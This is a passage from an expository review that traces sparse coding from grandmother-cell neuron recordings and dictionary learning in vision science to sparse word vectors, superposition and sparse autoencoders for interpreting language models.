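Researchers later found human neurons that seem to fit the grandmother view better. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find where the seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

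In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had driven a response. They made 993 recordings, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons whose impulses they could not separate. In 132 of the 993 recordings, the neurons responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

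One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, with about five impulses in 300 milliseconds. It was almost silent for the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers measured how well a threshold on the impulse count separated the seven photographs from the rest. They repeated the measurement with 99 random groups of seven pictures, and none did as well. Of the 132 responsive recordings, 51 passed this test for some person or thing, compared with about one expected by chance.

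Some responses depended on more than appearance. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not for other women dressed as Catwoman. A third recording responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. Its response therefore depended on what the patient thought the picture showed. But only eight of the 132 recordings responded to both a person or thing and its written name.

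*The Value of Failure in Science* describes how many science writers quickly connected these neurons with grandmother cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not, for three reasons. First, some of the recorded neurons responded to two different people or things. The Aniston neuron, for example, responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Second, half an hour is only enough time to test a tiny fraction of what a person knows. Third, if each neuron had only one preferred object, the chance of finding it in that time would be very small.

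Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned the last of these reasons into a calculation. Let a be the fraction of all the things a person knows that drive a given neuron. Before seeing data they treated every value of a as equally likely. If the neuron responds to s of the S pictures shown, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

$$f(a\mid s)=(S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

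If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the distribution for a, the fraction of all pictures it responds to, has an average of about 2%. If it responds to none, the average is still about 1%, because it might respond to a picture that was not shown. One neuron is therefore weak evidence, so the researchers extended the method to whole sessions and combined 1,425 recordings from 34 sessions. Their best estimate of a was 0.54%, with a likely range of 0.2% to 1%.

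They assumed that the region has about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about five million of them. They also assumed that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them. Plaut and McClelland report in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that a 2008 paper by Quian Quiroga and three colleagues estimated around two million neurons per object. The 2008 paper's title describes the code as "sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding".

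The same numbers are also evidence against a version of the grandmother view in which each neuron stands for only one object but many neurons stand for the same object. If each neuron stood for one of 20,000 things, a session with 42 recordings and 88 pictures would produce about 0.18 responses on average (42 × 88 / 20,000). Waydo and colleagues found about eight responsive recordings per session. The pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may have more neurons than other things, but they would need about 40 times as many to explain the difference.

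The estimate of a is less certain than this argument. Waydo and colleagues assumed that all neurons are equally sparse. With a at 0.54%, about 16 recorded units per session should have responded to about 18 pictures, but about 8 responded to about 16 pictures, which suggests that some neurons are much more selective than others. Electrodes also miss silent neurons, which would make the true fraction lower. The neurons might also signal that a picture is familiar or recent instead of what it shows. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) questions the classical view that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus represent a person's identity regardless of visual features.

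### From few active units to nameable causes

Barlow's doctrine is about brains, but a more general version of the argument applies to any code that describes its input with few active elements. It has five steps:

1. The input has separate causes.
2. Only a few of the causes are present at once.
3. The causes add up to produce the input.
4. The description with the fewest active elements recovers the causes.
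5. A person can name each recovered cause.

Requiring the elements to add up to the input helps give the units their meaning, because it rules out most arbitrary codes, which sparseness alone does not do. In the toy example, a code that gave each object an arbitrary pair of the six units would be as sparse as the code with units for shapes and colours. But suppose the input for each object is a shape pattern plus a colour pattern. The inputs for a red ball and a green cube then have the same total as the inputs for a green ball and a red cube. The shape-and-colour code fits this, because both pairs of objects use the units for ball, cube, red and green once each. In an arbitrary code, the two pairs of objects would usually use different units, and the patterns of those units would have the same total only by coincidence.

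The additive model often fails for images, because objects hide what is behind them. Suppose a card of brightness 7 covers the left half of a wall of brightness 3. The four-pixel patch is (7, 7, 3, 3), whereas adding card and wall would give (10, 10, 3, 3). The dictionary used earlier describes this patch as 5A + 2B, an even grey plus an edge, and neither coefficient is the brightness of the card or the wall. If stronger light raises the wall's brightness to 5, the patch becomes (7, 7, 5, 5), or 6A + 1B, so both coefficients change even though only the wall did. The additive model suits sounds better, since the sound waves from two speakers add.

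The idea of separate causes also has limits. An edge can have any orientation, so a finite dictionary has to divide the range into steps. Elements spaced 20° apart starting at 0° work as well as elements with the same spacing starting at 10°. Each element is easy to describe, but the divisions between them don't correspond to anything in the world. The number of causes acting at once also depends on whether we count objects or edges. A photograph may show only a handful of objects, while a small patch of grass in it contains a great many edges.

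### When the sparsest description is unique

Even if an input really is a sum of a few causes, a different dictionary might describe it equally sparsely. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2015) worked out when this cannot happen, in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data From Subsamples?* They assume that every input is an exact weighted sum of at most k elements from a true dictionary of m elements. They prove that, under two conditions, any dictionary of m elements that also describes every input with at most k of them must be the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of its elements. The scale can't be determined because doubling an element and halving its coefficient, or reversing the sign of both, leaves the sum unchanged.

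One condition concerns the dictionary. Two different sets of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero, must never produce the same input. This holds exactly when no group of 2k elements contains one that is a weighted sum of the others. The five-element dictionary for four-pixel patches fails for k = 2, since

$$A + D = (1,1,2,0) = C + 2E$$

Both descriptions use two elements, so the sparsest description of this patch is ambiguous.

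The other condition concerns the inputs, which must be numerous and varied enough. Hillar and Sommer prove that a suitable set of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

inputs is sufficient. The proof is mostly counting. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k elements from m. For each choice, take k × C(m, k) inputs made from those k elements, with coefficients varied so that any k of the inputs point in independent directions. The rival dictionary also has only C(m, k) sets of k elements, so at least k of these inputs must use the same rival set. Those k inputs determine the whole space that the true elements span, and the rival set must span the same space. Doing this for every choice matches each space in one dictionary with a space in the other. Two true sets that have only one element in common overlap only along that element, so the rival must contain an element in the same direction.

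For six elements with two active, the formula gives 450 inputs. For the 192 elements of the 1996 model, with ten active, it gives about 2 × 10³³. That many inputs are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer also derive bounds under other assumptions about how the data arise. Their theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because no one knows the true m and k for photographs, and image patches are not exact sums of a few elements. The 1996 tests on artificial images, which recovered the hidden elements, met the theorem's assumptions much more closely.

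The size of the dictionary matters too. If the toy objects always appear with the same strength of colour and shape, a dictionary with one element for each of the eight objects can describe any of them with one active element, whereas the dictionary of shapes and colours needs two. With eight elements allowed, the sparsest code is therefore the local one, which has no element for "red".

### Causes that occur together

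The method can also fail even when the dictionary has the right size. Suppose a patch has two possible causes, F = (1, 1, 0, 0) and G = (0, 0, 1, 1), which always have the same strength, and the dictionary has two elements. The table shows how many active elements each of three dictionaries needs for each possible patch.

| Patch | F and G | F and F+G | G and F+G |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
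| G alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the two causes always occur together, only the last row matters, and a single element F+G describes all the data. Nothing in the data would show that there were two causes. The L1 penalty also favors the single element. With all elements scaled to length 1, the penalty for the patch (1, 1, 1, 1) is 2.83 with separate elements and 2 with the joint one.

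More generally, the true causes form the dictionary that gives the sparsest codes only if "both" is the least common of the three patches. If F and G occur independently, this requires each to be present less than half the time. Recovering the causes here therefore requires them to be sparse as well as independent.

A subtler failure occurs when one cause never appears without the other. Suppose F is a beard and G is a face. Beards appear only on faces, so the case in the first row of the table never occurs, and the dictionary that minimises the objective contains G and F+G. The element for G looks like a face, so a person would naturally label its unit "face". But the unit is inactive whenever the face has a beard, so the label does not predict its behaviour on new inputs. If strengths vary, separate elements for F and G can become the better choice again, but only if the variation is large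 enough to make the joint element fit badly.

### Why edges looked meaningful

Olshausen and Field's learned elements resembled edges, which vision scientists already regarded as meaningful. Nearly forty years earlier, Hubel and Wiesel had found simple cells, which respond to edges. Principal components looked like failures because they resembled no known receptive field, but a person can describe them just as exactly. For example, a typical coarse component is a gradual change from dark on one side to light on the other. The learned elements therefore seemed better because they resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, not because they were easier to put into words.

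The resemblance between the learned elements and recorded cells is evidence about the cortex, but it is much weaker evidence that the elements are causes in the world. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist who proposed "gnostic" neurons for whole percepts in 1967, remarked that people and animals notice faces, objects and animals, not lines, edges or corners. Edges are useful elements in part because they often mark where an object ends, but shadows and painted stripes also produce them.

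Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same ambiguity in simple cells. A cell's response might correlate with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the cell represents all three. Baker and colleagues separately ask whether the information is useful to the animal, whether its format is easy for later stages to use, and whether they actually use it. The Aniston recordings are evidence that some neurons carry information about particular people in an easily usable format, but they do not test whether the rest of the patient's brain uses it.

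A label should also predict when a unit is active, which sparse coding makes harder for edges because units compete. A unit can be silent for a patch that contains its edge, as C and D were for (5, 9, 9, 5), so "responds to this edge" is an incomplete description even when the unit's element is clearly an edge. Some of the confidence that edges were the right elements came from knowing in advance which cells to look for. According to the article on Barlow's work, edge-like elements describe natural scenes sparsely but not a printed page, so the best elements also depend on the images.

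### Codes whose units have no names

A rival tradition in psychology holds that the search for nameable units is a mistake. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define a distributed representation as one in which each thing activates many units and each unit helps to represent many things. One advantage they describe is generalization. Somebody who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably raise their estimate that gorillas do too. A network with distributed representations does this automatically, because learning the fact changes the connections of the units active for chimpanzees, and many of those units are also active for gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes cancel the effect on the units that all apes share and leave it on the units that distinguish chimpanzees.

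If a network has one unit for each animal, learning about chimpanzees leaves the gorilla unit's connections unchanged. The network needs an extra mechanism to generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas, such as activity that spreads from one unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues admit that single units are easier to label, but warn that labels can give a false sense of understanding if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of connections.

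The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has defended single meaningful units against this tradition. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he explains that his version applies only to familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. In this version, a neuron responds most strongly to one category and less to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. A 2017 study by Chang and Tsao found that neurons in monkeys each follow one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", with a pattern over about 200 neurons representing each face. Bowers thinks this result has no bearing on his hypothesis because the monkeys did not know the people whose faces were used.

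Plaut and McClelland reply that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They also ask what counts as one thing. A person who looks at a tulip in a vase or eats a piece of toast meets that particular object only once, so no neuron could have learned to stand for it. A neuron for toast in general would avoid this problem but would treat buttered and unbuttered toast alike, and however finely one divides the categories, some situation will require a further distinction. Bowers answers that a person needs a unit for a particular tulip only if they can identify that tulip among others, and that the vividness of each tulip may come from other neurons active at the same time. This preserves the hypothesis for familiar things but leaves the details to a pattern over many neurons.

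The two sides also disagreed about the recordings in patients. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 things that drive a neuron might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland point out that the estimate was of distinct things. If each neuron stood for only one thing and the sparseness a were 0.2%, the whole region could represent at most 1/0.002 = 500 things.

Part of the dispute disappears once one specifies which things are being represented. Plaut and McClelland use a model of reading with units for letters and units for words. The letter units are local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because each word activates several letters and each letter appears in many words. Likewise, the toy sparse code's unit for "red" stands for one colour but helps represent three objects. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, therefore proposes calling a unit local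 if its activity has a meaning by itself, however many objects it responds to. By this definition, the units that Barlow imagined are local even though his code is sparse.

Roy cites as evidence an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients controlled a display through four of their own neurons, each of which responded to a different picture. The display showed two of the pictures overlaid, and the computer made one of them clearer when its neuron fired more. Patients made the target picture fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. The computer could evidently read each neuron individually, but it only had to distinguish pictures that the researchers had already matched to the neurons. The experiment does not show what else would have made the same neurons fire.

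A code can be sparse, with few units active at a time, even if each unit responds to unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland call this unrelatedness "perplexity". In the rat hippocampus, for example, few neurons fire at any place, but the same neuron can fire at entirely different places in two very similar rooms. Plaut and McClelland also expect sparseness to depend on the task. Networks develop sparser activity when similar inputs can require different responses, as in recognising words or faces, and denser activity, which generalises better, when similar inputs require similar responses.

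### Mixed selectivity

Neurons whose responses are hard to label can also be useful to downstream neurons. Miller and Fusi (2013) give the example of an animal that sees a cue picture, A or B, and then a second picture, A′ or B′. A downstream neuron should respond to the matching pairs, A with A′ and B with B′. Suppose one neuron is active only for A and another only for A′.

| Pair | Neuron for A | Neuron for A′ | Mixed neuron | Should the reader respond? |
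|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B, B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A, B′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| B, A′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

With the first two neurons alone, no weights can separate matching pairs from mismatched pairs, because the totals for the two matches always add up to the same number as the totals for the two mismatches. No unit could pick out red objects from the dense toy code for the same reason. Adding a third neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after the cue A solves the problem. With weights of −1, −1 and 2, the total is 0 for both matches and −1 for both mismatches, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them.

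The difficulty grows quickly with the number of variables. A weighted sum with a threshold can produce 14 of the 16 possible patterns of response from two neurons that each represent one on/off variable. With three neurons it can produce 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe the general principle that highly specialised neurons produce activity with few dimensions, which prevents a weighted sum from generating many responses that depend on several variables at once.

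Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found such mixtures in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning and short-term memory. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared. Many neurons responded to combinations of the pictures, their order and the type of task. The researchers could still decode each variable from the population after they removed the single neurons' selectivity for that variable. The activity had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the animals depended on the mixtures.

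These results are a problem for the claim that units should correspond to nameable causes, but less of a problem for sparseness. The mixed neuron in the table is active for one of the four pairs, while each specialised neuron is active for two. A code with one neuron for each pair would be sparser still, and would allow a later stage to pick out any set of pairs. But such a code needs a unit for every combination, and what an animal learns about A in one combination does not carry over to the others. Learning does carry over in the shape-and-colour code, where a red ball and a green cube add up to the same total as a green ball and a red cube. This property gives the units their meaning, but it also prevents a single weighted sum from picking out just the red ball and the green cube. Whether nameable units are an advantage therefore depends on what later stages do with them, and the same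 question arises for the sparse units that researchers extract from language models.

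## How the sparsity penalty passed from vision science to language models

Olshausen and Field's 1996 objective function penalized a model for the size of its coefficients. Statisticians and signal-processing engineers were developing the same kind of penalty at about the same time, for purposes unrelated to the brain. Over the next 25 years, researchers applied it to sounds, faces, words and eventually the internal activity of language models. Many of them called their results interpretable, but not all meant the same thing by it.

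### Few predictors that already have names

In 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed the lasso, a method for fitting a formula that predicts one quantity from many others. It chooses coefficients that minimize squared prediction error while keeping the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) under a limit. This makes some coefficients exactly zero, which Tibshirani argued makes the models interpretable.

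Suppose we want to predict house prices from four predictors that are uncorrelated and on the same scale. In this case the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount, here 2, stopping if it reaches zero.

| Predictor | Coefficient without penalty | Coefficient with lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 9 | 7 |
| Age | −4 | −2 |
| Distance to station | −1.5 | 0 |
| House number | 0.3 | 0 |

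The second formula is easy to read: bigger houses sell for more and older ones for less. This is partly because only two predictors are left, but also because somebody measured both and labeled the columns "floor area" and "age".

Suppose we have a hundred measurements of each house, and an algorithm learns its own dictionary of patterns to describe the houses. It might describe one house as 7 × pattern 41 + 2 × pattern 86. This is as short as the lasso's formula, but pattern 41 is an unlabeled list of a hundred numbers. To name it, someone has to look at the houses with the largest coefficients for pattern 41, guess what they have in common, and check the guess on other houses. Perhaps they are all Victorian terraces. But if half are terraces and half are lakeside cabins, there may be no suitable name for the pattern, however sparse the code is.

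The lasso has the same problem if its predictors lack clear meanings. If we replace floor area and age with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the coefficients become 3.5 and 9.2, and the lasso reduces them to 1.5 and 7.2. The formula still has two predictors, but neither is a familiar property of a house.

With the penalty |x| and a fixed dictionary, finding the coefficients for an image patch is a lasso problem. It is the same calculation as in the house-price example, with pixels in place of houses and dictionary elements in place of predictors. Olshausen and Field's algorithm also adjusts the dictionary elements, so they don't have the names that made the lasso's formulas readable.

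### Signals, parts and K-SVD

Basis pursuit, which Scott Chen, David Donoho and Michael Saunders developed in the 1990s, describes a signal, such as a sound, as a sum of dictionary elements. Of all the sums that rebuild the signal exactly, it finds the one with the lowest L1. In the earlier four-pixel example, this rule gives 5A + 4E rather than 7A − 2C + 2D. The user supplies the dictionary, for example a set of waves and short pulses, so each element still has a description.

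Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made a claim about learned elements in 1999. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates a table of data V by a product of two smaller tables:

$$V \approx WH$$

The columns of W are the dictionary elements, H holds the coefficients, and neither may contain negative numbers. When Lee and Seung applied this to photographs of faces, the elements looked like parts of faces, such as eyes and mouths. Principal components of the same photographs looked like whole, distorted faces. Lee and Seung suggested that brains could learn parts in this way because firing rates cannot be negative. In their work, a readable element was one a viewer could recognise as a part.

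Non-negative elements can only add, so they cannot cancel each other. For example, the patches could be F = (1, 1, 0, 0) and G = (0, 0, 1, 1). A dictionary with a uniform grey, A = (1, 1, 1, 1), and an edge, B = (1, 1, −1, −1), can build F as half of A plus half of B, because B cancels the right half of A. If no negative numbers are allowed, a two-element dictionary must contain F and G themselves, up to scale, to build both patches.

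This argument requires some images to contain only F and others only G. If every image contains both halves, and neither is more than twice as bright as the other, the elements (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) can also rebuild every image without negative numbers. So non-negativity is enough to recover the parts only if each is sometimes missing, which is close to the earlier condition that causes must be sparse.

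K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, became a standard way to learn a dictionary. It limits how many elements each input may use instead of penalizing their coefficients. After choosing coefficients for all the inputs, it updates one element at a time. It computes what the other elements leave unexplained in the inputs that use the element, then replaces the element with the single pattern that best fits these remainders. Its main uses were in image processing, for tasks such as filling in missing pixels, which do not require knowing what each element represents.

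### Word vectors and the word-intrusion test

Many language programs represent each word by a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Directions can also carry meaning. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". But a single position in the list, called a dimension, usually means nothing to a person. Rotating all the vectors together would change every number in them but none of the distances or angles between words.

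Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell (2012) learned word vectors that were sparse and non-negative from the start. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, instead applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to existing dense vectors. In one case they turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, 91% of them zero. They wrote that other fields had used such codes "to increase separability and interpretability", and cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on V1 among others.

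To measure interpretability, they used the word-intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues had introduced in 2009. The experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on one dimension and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top 10% on another. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to pick the intruder, which should be easy if the other four have something in common. In one example, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity".

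Three judges each answered 100 questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. They picked the intruder 57% of the time with the dense vectors and 71% with the sparse ones; random guessing would give 20%. If judges either saw the answer or guessed at random, they saw it in about 46% of the questions for dense vectors and 64% for sparse ones. The improvement is moderate, and by this estimate more than a third of the questions for sparse vectors had no evident answer.

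The test also has limits. Faruqui and colleagues used the dimensions whose values varied most, which may be easier to understand than typical ones. *SPINE* (2017), an early use of the sparse autoencoders that researchers later applied to language models, instead showed judges 300 dimensions drawn at random from 1,000. The test covers only the top four words for each dimension. In a code that is 91% zeros, the average dimension is active for 9,000 words in a vocabulary of 100,000, and most of these could be unrelated. The judges do not have to say what the four words have in common.

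In the same code, 9 percent of the 3,000 numbers in a word's sparse vector are nonzero. That is 270, almost as many as in the dense vector it replaced, so a large share of zeros does not guarantee a short description.

*Word Equations* (2020) returned to named elements, building its dictionary from the vectors of ordinary words and some grammatical concepts, so each dimension has a label from the start. Judges in the intrusion test did significantly better when they saw this label as a hint than they did with dimensions from ordinary sparse coding. However, such a dictionary can only contain concepts that someone has put into it.

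### Senses of a word

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason to expect word vectors to be sums. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Suppose that we labelled every "tie" in a large body of text by its sense and calculated a separate vector for each. Under Arora and colleagues' statistical model of how text arises, the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted average of these sense vectors, with weights equal to how often each sense occurs. If 60% of ties are clothing and 40% are matches,

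$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.6\,v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.4\,v_{\text{match}}$$

They tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and calculated a vector for the made-up word. For one standard kind of word vector, the average cosine between this vector and the predicted one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.91 with up to 1,000 pairs, and still 0.77 when made-up words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

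The sum alone does not reveal a word's senses, because one can split a vector into two others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by making different words share a small dictionary of elements. If "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" all have to use the same dictionary, an element for clothing is useful to all three. They used K-SVD to learn about 2,000 elements and allowed each word at most five. They called this "just *sparse coding*" and mentioned its use in neuroscience, but their argument depended on their model of text, not on anything about brains.

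The five elements for "tie" had these nearest words:

| Element | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat |
| 2 | season, teams, winning |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo |

The fifth element is a mistake, which Arora and colleagues say often happens with the last element or two. They also discarded about 100 elements that seemed to have no meaning. When they repeated the learning from different random starting points, a large fraction of the elements came out nearly the same.

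Their main check on meaning used dictionary senses. The program received an ambiguous word and 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as non-native English speakers. This test is stricter than word intrusion because the correct answers came from outside the method. But it tested the elements together with the original word vectors, since 2,000 elements are far too few to give every sense its own.

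### From word vectors to transformers

Olshausen was among the researchers who applied dictionary learning to language. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues learned 1,000 elements from 300-dimensional word vectors, using a sparsity penalty and non-negative coefficients. To name each element, they listed the words that accounted for the top 20% of its activity, weighted by how common the words were, and looked for what these had in common. They gave the name "superlative" to an element whose list began "strongest, funniest, largest, longest". They could not identify slightly under 10% of the elements, including some that were weakly active for more than a tenth of the vocabulary.

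They also tested whether an element's name predicted the effect of adding it to a word's vector. Adding four times the "female" element to the vector for "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and adding "vehicle" to "hospital" gave "ambulance". The names also helped explain oddities in the data. "King" contained a "bedding" element in vectors trained on web pages but not in those trained on Wikipedia, presumably because web pages advertise king-size beds. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the names would predict correctly.

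A word vector of this kind is the same wherever the word occurs. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, calculates a new vector for each occurrence of a word. It has a series of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), again including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to the 768-number vectors in BERT, a 12-layer transformer, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned one dictionary for all the layers because each layer adds to the same running total.

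One element was most active for "left" in the sense of departing. In texts that linguists had labelled by part of speech, the element's activity did not distinguish the verb "left" from other uses at the start of the network, but it nearly separated them by layer 4. A classifier that used only this activity scored 96.5% at identifying the verb, and a version of BERT trained for the task scored 96.3%. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. The result is good evidence for this interpretation of the element because the test included weak activations as well as strong ones, but it covered only one word.

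Another element seemed to respond to runs of adjectives. Yun and colleagues altered a phrase from a music review and measured the element's activity.

| Phrase | Activity |
|---|---|
| Original, with a run of enthusiastic adjectives | 9.5 |
| Other enthusiastic adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First few adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
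| Most adjectives replaced by a blank | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues concluded that the element matches the pattern. Its activity only partly fits that label, since a short run of emotional adjectives activated it more than a longer run of neutral ones. The element may also respond to the language of reviews, the source of most of its strongest examples. It would be hard to distinguish these explanations from a list of top examples alone.

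### Superposition

These studies showed that one can describe a network's vectors sparsely, but they did not explain why the network's own units are so hard to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a possible explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Many neurons in artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activities instead of a neuron of its own.

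In a space with n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network represents features with these nearly perpendicular directions, each active feature looks like slight activity in many others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it matters less when features are rarely active together.

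The smallest example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden number h. The network can store only x₁ and always output the average for x₂, or it can store both as h = x₁ − x₂ and read x₁ from positive values of h and x₂ from negative ones. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, h is 0.8 and the network recovers both values exactly. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the network recovers 0.3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

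Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and each is present with probability p, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared error is then p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for storing both.

| Share of inputs with a given feature | Error storing one | Error storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

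Storing both features is better when each is present less than 4/7 of the time. Elhage and colleagues found the same shift when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, a network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

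Sparseness plays a different role in superposition than in vision science, where researchers proposed that the neurons themselves are rarely active. In superposition, the features are rare, so the network can represent them with fewer neurons, which makes its own code dense. In Barlow's terms, the layer is more like the optic nerve than V1, and the sparse code exists only in the description a researcher works out afterwards.

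Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are sparse and drew on vision science to support the assumption. They pointed out that most places in an image contain no horizontal edge and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King, and added that the idea "goes back to classical work on vision and the statistics of natural images". They decided against defining features as properties that people can understand, because a network might use properties that nobody understands yet. Their working definition of a feature was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition leaves open whether a person can name any given feature.

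### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer's activity is a sum of a few feature directions, finding the directions is a dictionary-learning problem. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a small network with a single hidden layer. If **x** is the list of activities at one point in the language model, then

$$\mathbf c = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf x + \mathbf b),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x} = M^{T}\mathbf c = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf f_i$$

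Each row of M is a dictionary element **f**ᵢ, so Mx measures how well the input matches each element. The numbers in **b** act as thresholds. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves the coefficients **c**. The network rebuilds the input from these coefficients, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\mathbf x) = \lVert \mathbf x - \hat{\mathbf x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf c\rVert_1$$

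This is the 1996 cost function with the penalty |x|, except that the coefficients cannot be negative. Cunningham and colleagues kept every element at length 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths of theirs.

The main difference is how the two models calculate the coefficients. In the 1996 model, units inhibit one another until the cost stops falling. A sparse autoencoder calculates all the coefficients in one pass, without this inhibition. Suppose two elements of length 1 are **f**₁ = (1, 0) and **f**₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (0.8, 0.6), which equals **f**₂. The input's dot product is 0.8 with **f**₁ and 1 with **f**₂. In the 1996 model, the second unit inhibits the first by 0.8 × 1, which cancels the first unit's input and keeps it silent. In the autoencoder above, the first unit stays silent only if its threshold is at least 0.8, but then it also fails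 to respond when **f**₁ is present at a strength below 0.8.

Many autoencoders have separate weights for detecting and rebuilding. This solves the problem when there are only two elements, because the first unit can detect along a direction at right angles to **f₂**. In a heavily overcomplete dictionary, no direction is at right angles to all the other elements. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that recovery in a single step is guaranteed only when the elements overlap little, and that the concepts behind natural data may overlap a lot.

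The autoencoder finds the coefficients with one matrix multiplication, whereas Zhang and colleagues' iterative method needed up to 500 steps for a batch of words and Yun and colleagues' needed up to 1,000. This speed matters when training a dictionary on millions or billions of vectors.

The elements are also harder to interpret than those of the 1996 model because the input is different. Olshausen and Field used photographs, so each element was a small picture, and they could see that it looked like an edge. An element learned from a language model is a list of hundreds of numbers, which a person can interpret only from the texts that activate it or from how changing it affects the model.

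### The first results

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an early report on the method in 2022, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as evidence that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated a set of data. Like the artificial images in the 1996 paper, the report tests the method on data whose features are known, but it cannot show that real networks contain such features.

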